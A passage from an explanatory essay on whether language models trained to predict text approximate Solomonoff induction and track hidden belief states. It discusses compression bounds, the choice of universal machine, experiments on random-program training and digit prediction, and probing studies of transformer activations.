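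With the best possible compressor, this becomes conditional Kolmogorov complexity. K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it can read X. For any ordinary compressor C that also has access to X,

$$K(Y|X) \le |C(Y|X)| + K(C) + \text{constant}$$

Sutskever described this in terms of regret, meaning how much worse a method does than another that made better use of X. The ideal compressor has low regret because no other compressor can beat it by more than roughly the length of that compressor's own program. Regret can be low even when X is useless. If X is random noise, K(Y|X) is about the same as K(Y), but anyone using the ideal method would know that no other method could have gained much more from X.

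*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post about the talk, gives an example. Let X be a large set of unlabelled photographs and Y a smaller set with labels. Without X, a short program for the labels might have to contain all the weights of an image-recognition network. With X, the program can compute most of the weights by training a network on X, so it needs only the training code, the weights of one small extra layer, and corrections for any labels the network gets wrong.

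A neural network can't take an entire dataset as input in this way, but Sutskever argued that it doesn't have to, because of the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity:

$$K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + O(\log K(X,Y))$$

The shortest program that outputs both X and Y is about as long as the shortest program for X plus the shortest program that produces Y from X. So the best compression of the two files together already makes nearly the best use of X for compressing Y. In practice, developers can pool all their data and train one model to lower its total loss on it, which is close to what pretraining does. Sutskever thinks of a neural network as a small computer, and of gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters, as a search through the programs it can run. On this view, larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor.

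As evidence, Sutskever described iGPT, a transformer that OpenAI trained in 2020 to predict the next pixel of an image. As its predictions improved, a simple classifier that used its internal state got better at identifying what was in the images. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he took this as support for the idea that compression produces useful representations. It is a fair example of prediction helping with another task, although both tasks used images. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, iGPT fell slightly short of the best unsupervised methods of the time.

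Sutskever accepted that the analogy between the ideal compressor and a trained network doesn't hold everywhere. The Kolmogorov compressor searches all programs from scratch, while gradient descent makes small changes to a single network. He called gradient descent a weak search, whose result depends on the order of the data. He also said that a simpler explanation of GPT models' behaviour is that they learn what usually follows what in internet text. He added that his theory doesn't explain why a simple classifier is enough to read a network's internal state. K(Y|X) also ignores running time, so the shortest program that computes Y from X might take longer than the age of the universe to finish.

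### From low total loss to success at a task

Solomonoff's bound applies to the whole stream of data, while the sufficiency argument is about ability on tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Sutskever connects the two by adding the task to the stream, so that answering an exam question means predicting the text that follows it. This works in principle, but the exam may be a tiny part of the stream, and most of the errors could fall there. Suppose a deterministic source has a K(μ) of 1,000 bits. Each time the predictor gives the right answer to a two-choice question a probability of only 10 per cent, it adds 3.3 bits to its loss, so it could get 300 questions in a row wrong in this way without exceeding the bound.

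Such failures happen when a source changes its behaviour. Suppose a program prints 01 a million times and then only 1s. It is barely longer than a program that makes the same switch after four repetitions, because "a million" is easy to specify. After the millionth 01, Solomonoff's predictor would be almost sure that the next symbol was 0, and it would be wrong. It would recover within a few symbols, but those might be the symbols that mattered most to predict correctly.

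*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* describes another limitation. The predicted probability of a continuation that does not occur converges to the true probability, but the ratio of the two need not converge to one. The predictor may assign a probability of one in a million to a continuation whose true probability is one in a billion. This hardly affects its loss, but the estimate is a thousand times too high.

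Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, points out that Solomonoff's predictor handles one long sequence, while developers train language models on collections of separate documents. Joining the documents end to end can introduce patterns that come only from their order, for example if someone has sorted the files. Young's version starts with a weighted mixture of Solomonoff predictors and multiplies each one's weight by the probability it gave to each document. The total excess loss is then at most −log₂ of the starting weight on the process that generated the documents, so the average excess loss per document falls towards zero. This extends the guarantee to new documents of the same kind, but not to documents of a different kind.

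Jian Li accepts the slogan that compression is intelligence only for inductive inference, where the data are already given. He argues that the slogan leaves out exploration, such as deciding which experiment to run or which theorem is worth proving. He considers the reply that predicting the next token better would require exploring the world, but finds this strained. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, adds actions and rewards to Solomonoff's predictor.

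### Short programs and human causes

If a mathematician works out the digits of π by hand and publishes them, the shortest program that prints them just computes π and doesn't model her. If she makes mistakes, the program also needs enough information to reproduce them, but that could still be far less than a model of her mind. Solomonoff's theory scores programs only by their length and what they print, and, as *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* notes, it doesn't assume that a model has internal representations.

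The mixture contains realistic programs. *Solomonoff induction*, an article on the forum LessWrong, notes that one of them is an exact copy of the reader trying to guess the next symbol. But this copy starts with a very low weight because it is so complex, and it could gain weight only by predicting the data better than simpler programs do.

Defenders of the sufficiency argument can reply that most writing differs from a table of digits because what people know and want affects their words on every page. A program that leaves this out therefore keeps predicting less accurately. If modelling some human trait adds a million bits to the program and saves 0.01 bits per token, the saving exceeds the added length after 100 million tokens. That is a good reason to expect the ideal predictor to capture common human traits in some form.

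The argument is weaker for rare abilities. Solving the murder in the first section's detective novel saves about 3 bits. If the ability to solve murders took a million bits to describe and helped with nothing else, it would save more bits than it took to describe only after about 300,000 novels. The argument therefore has to assume that the same ability helps with many other kinds of text. This is plausible for reasoning in general, but a defender has to show it for each ability.

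Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs explains the predictor's success. One can construct the same family of predictors as mixtures with any computable set of weights, as long as every source gets a positive weight. The proof of the bound requires only that the true source have one. He concludes that the guarantee comes from including every computable source, and that it is unclear what simplicity adds.

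### The choice of machine

The forecasts depend on the choice of machine because program lengths do. For example, one machine could have a one-bit program that prints 01010101 and then only 1s, and require a 1,000-bit password before running anything else. After the password, it behaves like the toy machine above. Having seen 01010101, the predictor based on this machine assigns almost all its probability to a 1 coming next. If a 0 comes instead, it loses about 1,004 bits on that symbol, and from then on its forecasts match the toy machine's. The same construction works with a full universal machine, and the password can be any length, so a bad enough choice of machine can make the bound arbitrarily large, as Young notes.

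The usual defence is that changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the total loss, however long the sequence. Between ordinary programming languages, that number is at most the length of an interpreter, and even a megabyte is negligible when spread over a trillion tokens. This defence works for average loss but not for a single hard token, because the eight million bits in a megabyte far exceed the 3 bits at stake in the murderer's name. Two reasonable machines could favour different suspects without either violating its bound. Sterkenburg adds that two Solomonoff predictors need not converge on the same forecasts for every sequence. He also thinks that arguing that some machines are more natural than others amounts to arguing for a particular inductive bias, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

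### Approximating an uncomputable ideal

No model that runs on a computer has Solomonoff's guarantee, by an argument that Sterkenburg adapts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, a short program can generate a sequence that defeats it. The program needs only the predictor's code and a few extra lines. At each step, it calculates the predictor's forecast and outputs a symbol to which the forecast gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor therefore loses at least one bit on every symbol, and its total loss grows without limit. Because a program generates the sequence, Solomonoff's predictor would learn it after a finite total loss.

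This matters less in practice than in principle, because people don't write books to defeat a particular predictor. Solomonoff, in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, maintained that incomputability "in no way inhibits" practical use of his method, and he proposed the ideal as a gold standard for real systems to approach. The obvious way to approach it is to run all programs up to a certain length for a limited time, then raise both limits. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, describes M as enumerable, so such estimates can approach it steadily from below. But a forecast is the ratio of two values of M, and as both estimates rise, their ratio can move towards the right answer or away from it. The user can never be sure how far off the ratio is.

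Sterkenburg's main objection is that any computable predictor, however bad, counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and set of limits. Saying that a neural network approximates the ideal is therefore uninformative until someone specifies the machine and how to measure closeness. He thinks it is more useful to study which patterns a network learns readily and which it tends to miss. Jian Li is more sympathetic and adopts the working hypothesis that language models roughly approximate Solomonoff's predictor. He would first revise the theory to account for limits on a model's size, functions that a transformer cannot represent, and patterns that a short program can produce but no efficient method can learn.

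## Whether trained language models approximate Solomonoff induction

The claim that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor can mean three things: that training on suitable data can teach a network to imitate the predictor, that ordinary pretraining on text already does this, or only that networks share the predictor's bias toward simple explanations. The evidence that networks can learn the imitation from suitable data is fairly good, at least on a small scale. The evidence that pretraining on text has the same effect is much weaker.

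### Training a network on random programs

Suppose a developer makes each training sequence by picking a coin with a random bias and tossing it repeatedly. The network can't memorize the bias, because it changes with every sequence, so it has to infer it from the tosses so far. The predictor with the lowest possible loss averages over every bias, weighting each by how often it occurs in training and how well it fits the tosses. If the developer instead makes each sequence by running a random program on a universal machine, the best predictor is Solomonoff's, because a universal machine fed random bits produces strings with exactly the probabilities M(x) of the previous section.

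Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with a tiny programming language of seven instructions. Some programs run forever, so the team stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols of output. They proved that the resulting distribution approaches M as such limits rise. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the team also changed the odds of drawing each program, which produced 137 times as many interesting ones. In theory this does no harm, because as long as every program keeps some chance of being drawn, the new mixture is Solomonoff's mixture for a different universal machine.

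The researchers trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. They first tested how close the networks could get to an ideal predictor, using a simpler data source for which the ideal can be computed. The odds of each bit in this source depend on a varying number of the bits just before it. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory) matched the ideal predictor almost exactly.

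Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss on sequences printed by random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared each network's loss with the length of a shortened version of the program that had printed the sequence. Every network's loss was lower than that length, though the networks never saw the program. But the ideal predictor would also have a lower loss, since it adds up the weights of all programs that print the sequence, so we can't tell from this comparison how far the networks are from the ideal.

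They then took the networks trained only on random programs and tested them on other data. Transformers did best on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, though the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs did best on the source with the varying memory.

All the networks had been trained on sequences of at most 256 symbols. The transformers failed badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, even for the source on which they had matched the ideal predictor, which works at any length. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review by members of the same group, suggests that the cause may be the numbers that encode each symbol's position, which had never gone that high in training. The failure is a serious gap in the transformers' approximation of Solomonoff induction, because Solomonoff's bound holds for sequences of any length.

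### The argument that text is enough

The review argues that ordinary pretraining is a rough version of the same experiment. Code, mathematics and literature come from so many different processes that a large collection of text resembles the output of a very wide, if biased, range of programs. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, offer a more formal argument:

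1. Take a trained model and a text x. Write a program that contains x in compressed form, using the model and arithmetic coding, along with the number of decoding steps and a random seed. The program decodes x and then uses the seed to let the model continue it. The model's weights are part of the universal machine, so they add nothing to the program's length.
2. This program's output begins with x, so the program counts towards M(x). Adding up the weights of such programs for all possible seeds gives a quantity M̄(x), which can't exceed M(x).
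3. Lower loss means a shorter compressed text and so a larger M̄(x). Training therefore pushes M̄(x) up towards M(x).
4. Use M̄ in place of M to predict the next token. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the result is approximately the model's own prediction.

The conclusion follows only if M̄ is close to M, and the argument doesn't show this. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, point out that a lower bound can rise without getting near the quantity it bounds. They add that Wan and Mei's later version explicitly assumes that M̄ is close to M.

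The digits of π show how large the gap can be. A model that can't compute π and gives each digit a probability of 0.1 needs about 3.3 million bits to encode a million digits, but a program of a few thousand bits can print them. M̄ is then smaller than M by a factor of more than 2^3,000,000, and Solomonoff's predictor gives the correct next digit a probability close to 1, compared with the model's 0.1.

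Step 4 also works for any model, including an untrained one that gives every token equal odds, because arithmetic coding turns the model's probabilities into code lengths and step 4 turns those lengths back into probabilities. This is a concrete case of Sterkenburg's objection from the previous section, since the step applies equally to good and bad predictors. Building the weights into the machine also means choosing a machine that makes whatever the model already predicts look simple.

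Young and Witbrock earlier proposed treating transformers as bounded approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. Young now says that both this work and Wan and Mei's leave out training on a dataset.

Zenil and colleagues argue that a model reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing the distribution of its training data, and that nothing in the loss favours short programs. The networks trained on random programs moved towards Solomonoff's predictor because the preference for short programs was in their data. The same training on web text moves a network towards the distribution of web text. This is correct, but as Zenil and colleagues accept, a network might still learn something like a search over programs because that helps it predict text.

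Some evidence also suggests that language models don't combine hypotheses the way an ideal predictor would. Suppose an ideal predictor sees data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses, and then extends the data by sampling from its own predictions. Its forecast may change as it does so, but the average change must be zero. The review reports that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this rule in leading language models, but argues that the theory guarantees that a network will follow the rule only if it has reached the lowest possible loss.

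### Language models as digit predictors

Zenil and colleagues also tested language models directly. They defined 177,591 small programs that print endless streams of 0s, 1s and 2s. Some programs repeat one digit or a block of up to five, and the rest use the previous one or two digits to look up the next in a fixed table. A computer can run all the programs, so it can calculate exactly the mixture that weights them by length. The simplest programs take 3.58 bits to describe and the most complex take 20.43, so each of the simplest gets about 117,000 times the weight of each of the most complex.

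They used the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code as a baseline. It predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far and ignores the order. A mixture that gives the KT code a tenth of its total weight needs at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32, more bits than the KT code to encode any stream. The same reasoning limits how far Solomonoff's predictor can fall behind any computable predictor.

The team then fed streams of digits to 26 versions of open language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the three digits and rescaled them to add up to one. Each model's score was its deficit against the KT code on the stream where it did worst. After 24 digits, every model's deficit exceeded 3.32 bits. The smallest was 4.5 bits, the median 36.5 and the largest 128. The median deficit is about 1.5 bits per digit, so the model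 gave each correct digit, on average, about a third of the probability that simple counting gave it.

But Solomonoff's own predictor might fail this test. It includes the KT code with a weight that depends on the length of a program for it. If that program took 50 bits on the chosen machine, the predictor could trail the KT code by up to 50 bits, more than the median model did. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could have a guarantee with a larger number than 3.32.

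A better test is whether the deficit stops growing, since any fixed weight limits it. Over 256 digits, the deficits of the three models nearest the yardstick levelled off at between 7 and 13 bits. Those of three others kept growing, which is harder to reconcile with a universal mixture. But they grew more slowly than the streams, so the average deficit per digit still shrank.

The results also depend on how the researchers presented the digits. Rescaling discards the probability a model gives to anything other than the three digits. One model lost as much as 83 per cent this way, and the three models that levelled off lost the most. The team also measured how closely each model's losses followed program length, on a scale where 0 matches the exact mixture and 1 matches the KT code. Larger models seemed closer to the mixture in one family and further from it in another. Adding a space after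 each digit moved one model from 2.47 to −1.74. Zenil and colleagues conclude that they can't establish any effect of model size.

The experiment counts against the strong claim that pretraining on text already produces a good approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. These streams are very simple, and several models predicted at least some of them much worse than a program that only counts digits. But the models had to predict each digit immediately, without reasoning in writing or writing and running a program. The paper argues for systems that search explicitly through programs. Its title makes a broader claim than this test can support, but in the text the team limits its conclusion to these models as next-digit predictors, on this class of programs and in this format.

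### The preference for simple explanations

Networks may still share Solomonoff's preference for simplicity without sharing the rest of his method. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite work by Dingle, Valle-Pérez, Mingard and others which suggests that a network with random parameters is more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. This resembles a universal machine running on random bits, where short programs come up more often. The bias would help a network when it has little data, because many functions fit a small dataset and training would tend to find a simple one.

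Trained models seem to have a similar preference when they learn from examples in a prompt, according to two studies the review cites, one by Deora and colleagues and one by Elmoznino and colleagues. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) relates this kind of learning to prequential coding, whose total code length is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data. A learner that finds a simple rule after a few examples keeps this total low. The total includes the length of the learning program, which is negligible for gradient descent. But when a pretrained model learns from its prompt, the learning program is the model itself, including its weights. Low losses on the prompt therefore don't show that the model has found a short description of the data, because much of the description may already be in the weights.

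A preference for simplicity also falls far short of Solomonoff induction. Zenil and colleagues note that an ordinary compressor that looks for repeated strings also prefers simplicity, although it misses most of what a program can express. Weighting programs by length does not always help either. In another of their experiments, predictors saw the first 16 bits of a sequence and had to predict the next 64. A mixture that weighted the candidate programs by length got 65 per cent of the bits right, while one that gave equal weight to every program consistent with the first 16 bits got 75 per cent. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54 per cent, barely better than chance. The experiment used only 48 sequences from an artificial collection, so it is weak evidence about text. But the result is consistent with Sterkenburg's view that the benefit comes from having the right program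 among the candidates.

### How much of the guarantee survives

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, bounded how much Solomonoff's guarantee would weaken if training brought a network close to the ideal mixture. If the network's excess loss over the ideal mixture is η bits per sequence, averaged over the training distribution, then its total squared error exceeds the ideal's by at most 0.69η, averaged over the same distribution. A small excess loss therefore adds little squared error on average.

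For a single source μ, their bound on the total squared error is of the order of

$$K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

The first term is Solomonoff's original bound. The second term doubles with each bit added to the source's description. They proved that for infinitely many sources, some network with an excess loss of η performs this badly.

The proof uses openings that are rare in training. Suppose the ideal mixture gives a certain opening a probability of one in a million, and a network matches the ideal everywhere except after this opening, where it gives 0 and 1 equal odds for the next 10,000 bits. This adds at most 0.01 bits to the network's average loss, because the opening almost never occurs. On a source that always begins with this opening, however, the network predicts the next 10,000 bits no better than chance.

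Real models are much further from the ideal than 0.01 bits per token. By the corrected scaling law, Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.23 bits per token, or roughly 470 bits over a passage of 2,048 tokens. This total grows with the length of the text, so the fixed ceiling on total excess loss in Solomonoff's theorem does not apply. The models are still guaranteed to predict fairly well on average on text like the training data, but the guarantee gets weaker for rarer types of text. If a type makes up a fraction λ of the training data, the bound on its error contains a term proportional to η/λ. There is no guarantee for types of text that are absent from training.

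Developers can strengthen the guarantee for a rare type of task by adding more real or synthetic examples of it. Li and Teng see this as a reason to mix the output of random programs into ordinary training data, as Grau-Moya and colleagues had suggested. The review also cites Shinnick and colleagues, who found that transformers pretrained on data from simple procedures develop separate internal modules for algorithmic reasoning.

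Adding random programs to the training data improves the guarantee for random programs as a group, but it may do little for a particular task that people care about. If a tenth of the data came from random programs, a task that took 100 bits to describe would make up about one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of that tenth. The task would almost certainly never appear in training, and the bound on the network's error on it would be too large to be informative.

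## Why accurate prediction requires tracking the hidden source

The evidence that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor is weak, but link 3 doesn't require that they do. It concerns only one source, people writing about the world, and holds that a model can't predict their text well without tracking what produced it. A version of this claim has been proved for optimal predictors.

### Two writers

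Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people writes a text that contains only the letters "a" and "b". The first writer types "a" with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, choosing each letter independently. The reader doesn't know who is writing, so at the start both letters are equally likely. Once the text begins "aa", the reader can work out the odds for the next letter:

1. The first writer produces "aa" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
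2. The probability that the first writer is at work is therefore 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.988.
3. The probability that the next letter is "a" is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1 ≈ 0.890.

If the next letter is an "a", the reader needs 0.17 bits to encode it. A "b" would take 3.2 bits, but it is unlikely, so the third letter takes 0.50 bits on average. In a long text the average falls to 0.47 bits per letter, the entropy of either writer. A predictor that ignores who is writing gives both letters even odds at every step, so it always needs 1 bit per letter. The whole difference comes from inferring which letter an unseen mind prefers, and that preference is all there is to know about this mind.

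To forecast the next letter, the reader only has to remember the number of a's minus the number of b's, because each "a" multiplies the odds in favour of the first writer by nine and each "b" divides them by nine. The texts "aa", "baaa" and "abaa" all lead to the same forecast. After 100 letters there are about 10³⁰ possible texts but only 101 possible values of this difference.

The difference is a sufficient statistic for prediction, meaning a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) calls this property predictive sufficiency and applies it to the summary that a transformer passes to its final prediction step.

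### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, found the smallest summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the entire future. They put two histories in the same causal state if both give the same probabilities to every possible continuation. In the two-writer text, each value of the difference is one causal state. Strictly, these are transient states, because an endless text would reveal who is writing. Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" to mean only that one kind of event regularly follows another.

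The causal states provably predict as well as the complete history. Any other summary of the history that predicts equally well must distinguish histories from different causal states, except for histories with a total probability of zero. It may draw further distinctions, but these use memory without improving prediction. The proofs assume that the statistics of the source don't change over time, which is not quite true of human writing.

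A predictor that merges two histories with different distributions over futures must use one forecast for both. In an example from Chedid, two contexts are equally common, and a certain token follows the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. If a predictor treats them as the same context, its best forecast for that token is 0.5, and its average loss is 0.53 bits higher than if it treated them separately. Splitting a causal state doesn't improve prediction, because both parts have the same distribution over futures.

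Although language models train only on the next token, minimizing the loss on every token requires them to keep distinctions that matter only later. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeatedly prints a 0, a 1 and a random bit, in that order. If a reader joins at an unknown point and sees "01" or "10", the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it turns out to be 0, the bit after that must be 0 following "010" and 1 following "100". A predictor that had merged "01" with "10" could not tell these cases apart, so its loss on that bit would be 1 bit instead of zero.

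### Belief states

Researchers usually test these ideas with hidden Markov models. Such a source is always in one of several hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state (or stays put) with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows the probabilities but sees only the tokens can at best hold a probability distribution over the hidden states, called the belief state. After a token x, the belief state η becomes

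$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where the entry in row i and column j of the matrix T^(x) is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. For the two writers, who never swap places, the belief state after two a's goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) to (0.988, 0.012).

Tracking a source can require more states than the source itself has. RRXOR, one of the sources that Shai and colleagues used, emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has five hidden states, but an observer needs 36 belief states to track it. Another source, Mess3, has three hidden states. Its belief states are points in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state, and together these points form a fractal.

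### Belief states inside small transformers

Shai and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether transformers represent belief states. They quote Sutskever's remark about the underlying reality behind a token and call the intuition "natural, but not formal". To make it testable, they trained a small transformer on the output of Mess3 and calculated the correct belief state for every input. They recorded the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for each token, and used linear regression to look for the belief states in them.

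The regression recovered the fractal that the theory had predicted. The fractal sharpened during training and also appeared on inputs that were not used to fit the regression. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

The fractal alone doesn't show that the network represents more than its next-token forecast. In Mess3, each belief state is a linear function of the next-token probabilities, as Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. A network that represented only those probabilities would therefore produce the same fractal.

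RRXOR provides better evidence, because many of its belief states give identical next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between states inside the network with the distances between the true belief states and got an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When they compared the network's distances with those between next-token probabilities, R² was only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions it did not need for predicting the next token. However, no single layer contained the whole belief state, and the regression worked only on the activations of all the layers together.

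*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied how a one-layer transformer computes these states. The update rule above processes tokens in order, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all earlier tokens at once. The paper found that attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier token, calculated as if that token were the only evidence, giving less weight to more distant tokens. The rest of the layer turns this sum into something close to the correct belief state.

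### From toy sources to language models

A belief state over everything that might lie behind a human text would need more dimensions than a network's activations have, so a language model could hold it only in compressed form. One way to compress it is to keep a separate belief about each independent part. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a single stream of tokens that merged five independent sources. A joint belief about all five takes 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take 10 in total, and the trained transformer used about 11.

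The team then replaced some tokens with random ones, which creates dependencies that separate beliefs can't represent. The networks still started with separate beliefs and added dimensions only later in training, even though this made their early predictions worse. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two sources that respond to each other's output, and reports an R² of at least 0.992 for the beliefs about each source.

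Text is harder to test, because nobody knows its hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addressed this by adding a known hidden state. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the current one switched to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a network of 110 million parameters on the text alone. An ideal observer could identify the current direction 76 per cent of the time, and a linear readout of the network was right 58 per cent of the time. The readout's R² against the ideal observer's beliefs was 0.49. For a second network, trained on text where the direction jumped at random instead of to a neighbour, the R² on the same documents was 0.41. Most of the first network's success therefore came from recognizing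 how each direction affects the words, and only a little from knowing how the directions follow one another.

Pretrained models can also infer a new source from their prompt. Sarfati and colleagues (*The Shape of Beliefs*, 2026) gave a model numbers drawn from a distribution and found its changing estimate of that distribution in the activations. Balcells and colleagues gave six open models, each with at most nine billion parameters, 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. They chose sources that the models predict well and designed 30 of them for the study, so the models are unlikely to have seen those 30 before. Linear readouts of the activations recovered the belief states with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing an unrelated belief state into the same part of the activations made the predictions much worse, while writing in the correct one did not, which is evidence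 that the models use this information.

For ordinary text, the evidence is thin. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features arranged like belief states and selected 13 candidates. In five of them, the position within the group predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of these five also passed a second test, which checked whether pushing the activations towards a state changed the model's writing to match. This group seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

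### How good the predictor has to be

Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorem is about perfect predictors, and no language model is one. Chedid uses a formula that extends the argument to imperfect ones. If a model predicts from a summary S of the text so far, then

$$\text{excess loss} = I(\text{next token};\,\text{past}\mid S) + \text{error in using } S$$

The first term on the right is the information about the next token that the past contains but S has lost. Neither term can be negative, so a model with a small excess loss can't have lost much information about the next token. This version of link 3 applies to real models.

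How much the formula guarantees depends on how far the model's loss exceeds the optimum. By the corrected scaling law, Chinchilla's excess is about 0.23 bits per token. Suppose the two writers typed "a" with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Knowing which writer was typing would then reduce the loss by only 0.0003 bits per letter, so a predictor could ignore the writer's identity and still be much closer to optimal than Chinchilla. The formula therefore guarantees that a good model tracks whatever strongly affects many words, such as the language and the topic, but it doesn't guarantee that the model tracks facts that rarely matter, such as the solution of a detective novel.

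A cruder method may also come close. The KT code from the previous section only counts letters, without representing the two writers. After "aa" it gives "a" a probability of 0.833, so encoding another "a" takes 0.26 bits. Over 1,000 letters it uses at most 6 bits more than a predictor that is given the writer's identity. Counting works here because these writers are so simple. There may well be no such shortcut for human text, but the theorem does not show that.

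### Worlds that produce the same text

One person could replace the two writers by tossing a coin before starting and favouring "a" or "b" for the rest of the text, depending on the result. This would not change the probability of any text or the causal states, so no predictor could determine from the text alone whether there are two writers or one.

Infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce any given data stream, and Shai and colleagues expect a network to learn the belief states of a minimal one. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found that several types of network represent certain sources in fewer dimensions than any ordinary hidden Markov model of those sources would need. The hidden states that a network tracks may therefore not correspond to anything in the mechanism that produced the data.

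Defenders can answer that a difference that never shows up in any text is useless for predicting text, and that scientists also choose between theories that fit the same evidence. More varied text also narrows the possibilities, since a diary, a bank statement and a neighbour's letter about the same person rule out more than the diary alone. The objection is therefore serious for Sutskever's claim that good prediction means understanding the underlying reality, but less serious for the claim that good prediction leads to useful abilities.

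### Prediction and action

Causal states keep only the information that helps predict the text, but choosing an action may require other information. Suppose two borrowers write in exactly the same way, but only one repays loans. If the text never mentions repayment, an optimal predictor can treat them as the same person, but a lender needs to tell them apart. Kim (2026) makes the general point in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that a state sufficient for predicting observations need not be sufficient for choosing actions.

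Kim adds that passive prediction doesn't show what would happen if someone intervened. A forecaster can use a record of barometer readings and storms to predict storms from the barometer, but not to determine whether turning the needle by hand would cause one.

One reply is that, according to *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series*, states that are sufficient for prediction also support the best prediction strategy for any reasonable loss function. They are therefore enough for any choice that doesn't change the text and whose outcome depends only on what the text will contain. The other reply, from Kim, is that an exact belief state over the true hidden states is sufficient for both prediction and control if the rules for transitions, observations and rewards are known. A text predictor isn't given those rules, but people do write about loans that went bad and experiments in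 which someone intervened. The gap between prediction and action should therefore be smallest where people have recorded what they did and what happened, and largest for skills that nobody writes down.

### Information in an unusable form

The theorem concerns what a predictor must distinguish, not how it stores the distinctions. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and must carry everything it will need in a fixed-size memory, so the theorem applies directly to that memory. A transformer can look back at all the tokens in its context, and the complete text is itself a sufficient statistic. Shai and colleagues concede that the implication for transformers is much less obvious. They cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts RRXOR perfectly although its activations do not represent the belief states linearly.

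A network can therefore predict perfectly without storing belief states in a convenient form. The regressions suggest that ordinary training favours such a form, but the model may make little use of a state that researchers can read. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies models that recommend flights to users whose preferences they must infer. The models' choices were no closer to ideal where the researchers could decode the beliefs more accurately, and the readouts could not show whether the beliefs affected the choices at all.

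A model's activations can also contain a good estimate of the belief state that the model doesn't fully use in its predictions. In most cases that Balcells and colleagues examined, a readout fitted to the activations predicted the next letter better than the model's own output did. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only about as well as a program that sees the last four or so letters, although its activations contained a good estimate of the belief state. In Chedid's formula, this is error in using the summary.

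The probabilities that a perfect predictor gives to all possible continuations determine the causal state by definition, so anyone could recover the state from enough of these probabilities without looking inside the predictor. But the number of continuations grows exponentially with their length, and inferring the state from them could take more computation than solving the problem from scratch. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks hold their states in a form that is useful for other tasks, and researchers have run some with Othello games and simulated orbits.

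## Tests of whether trained predictors contain world models

The Amazon review experiment that gave Sutskever part of his confidence was an early test of this kind. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) spent a month training a network with 4,096 internal units to predict the next character in the Amazon reviews. They then fed it film reviews and tried to tell from its internal state whether each one was positive. A threshold on the value of a single unit classified 92.3 per cent of the film reviews correctly, and using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9 per cent.

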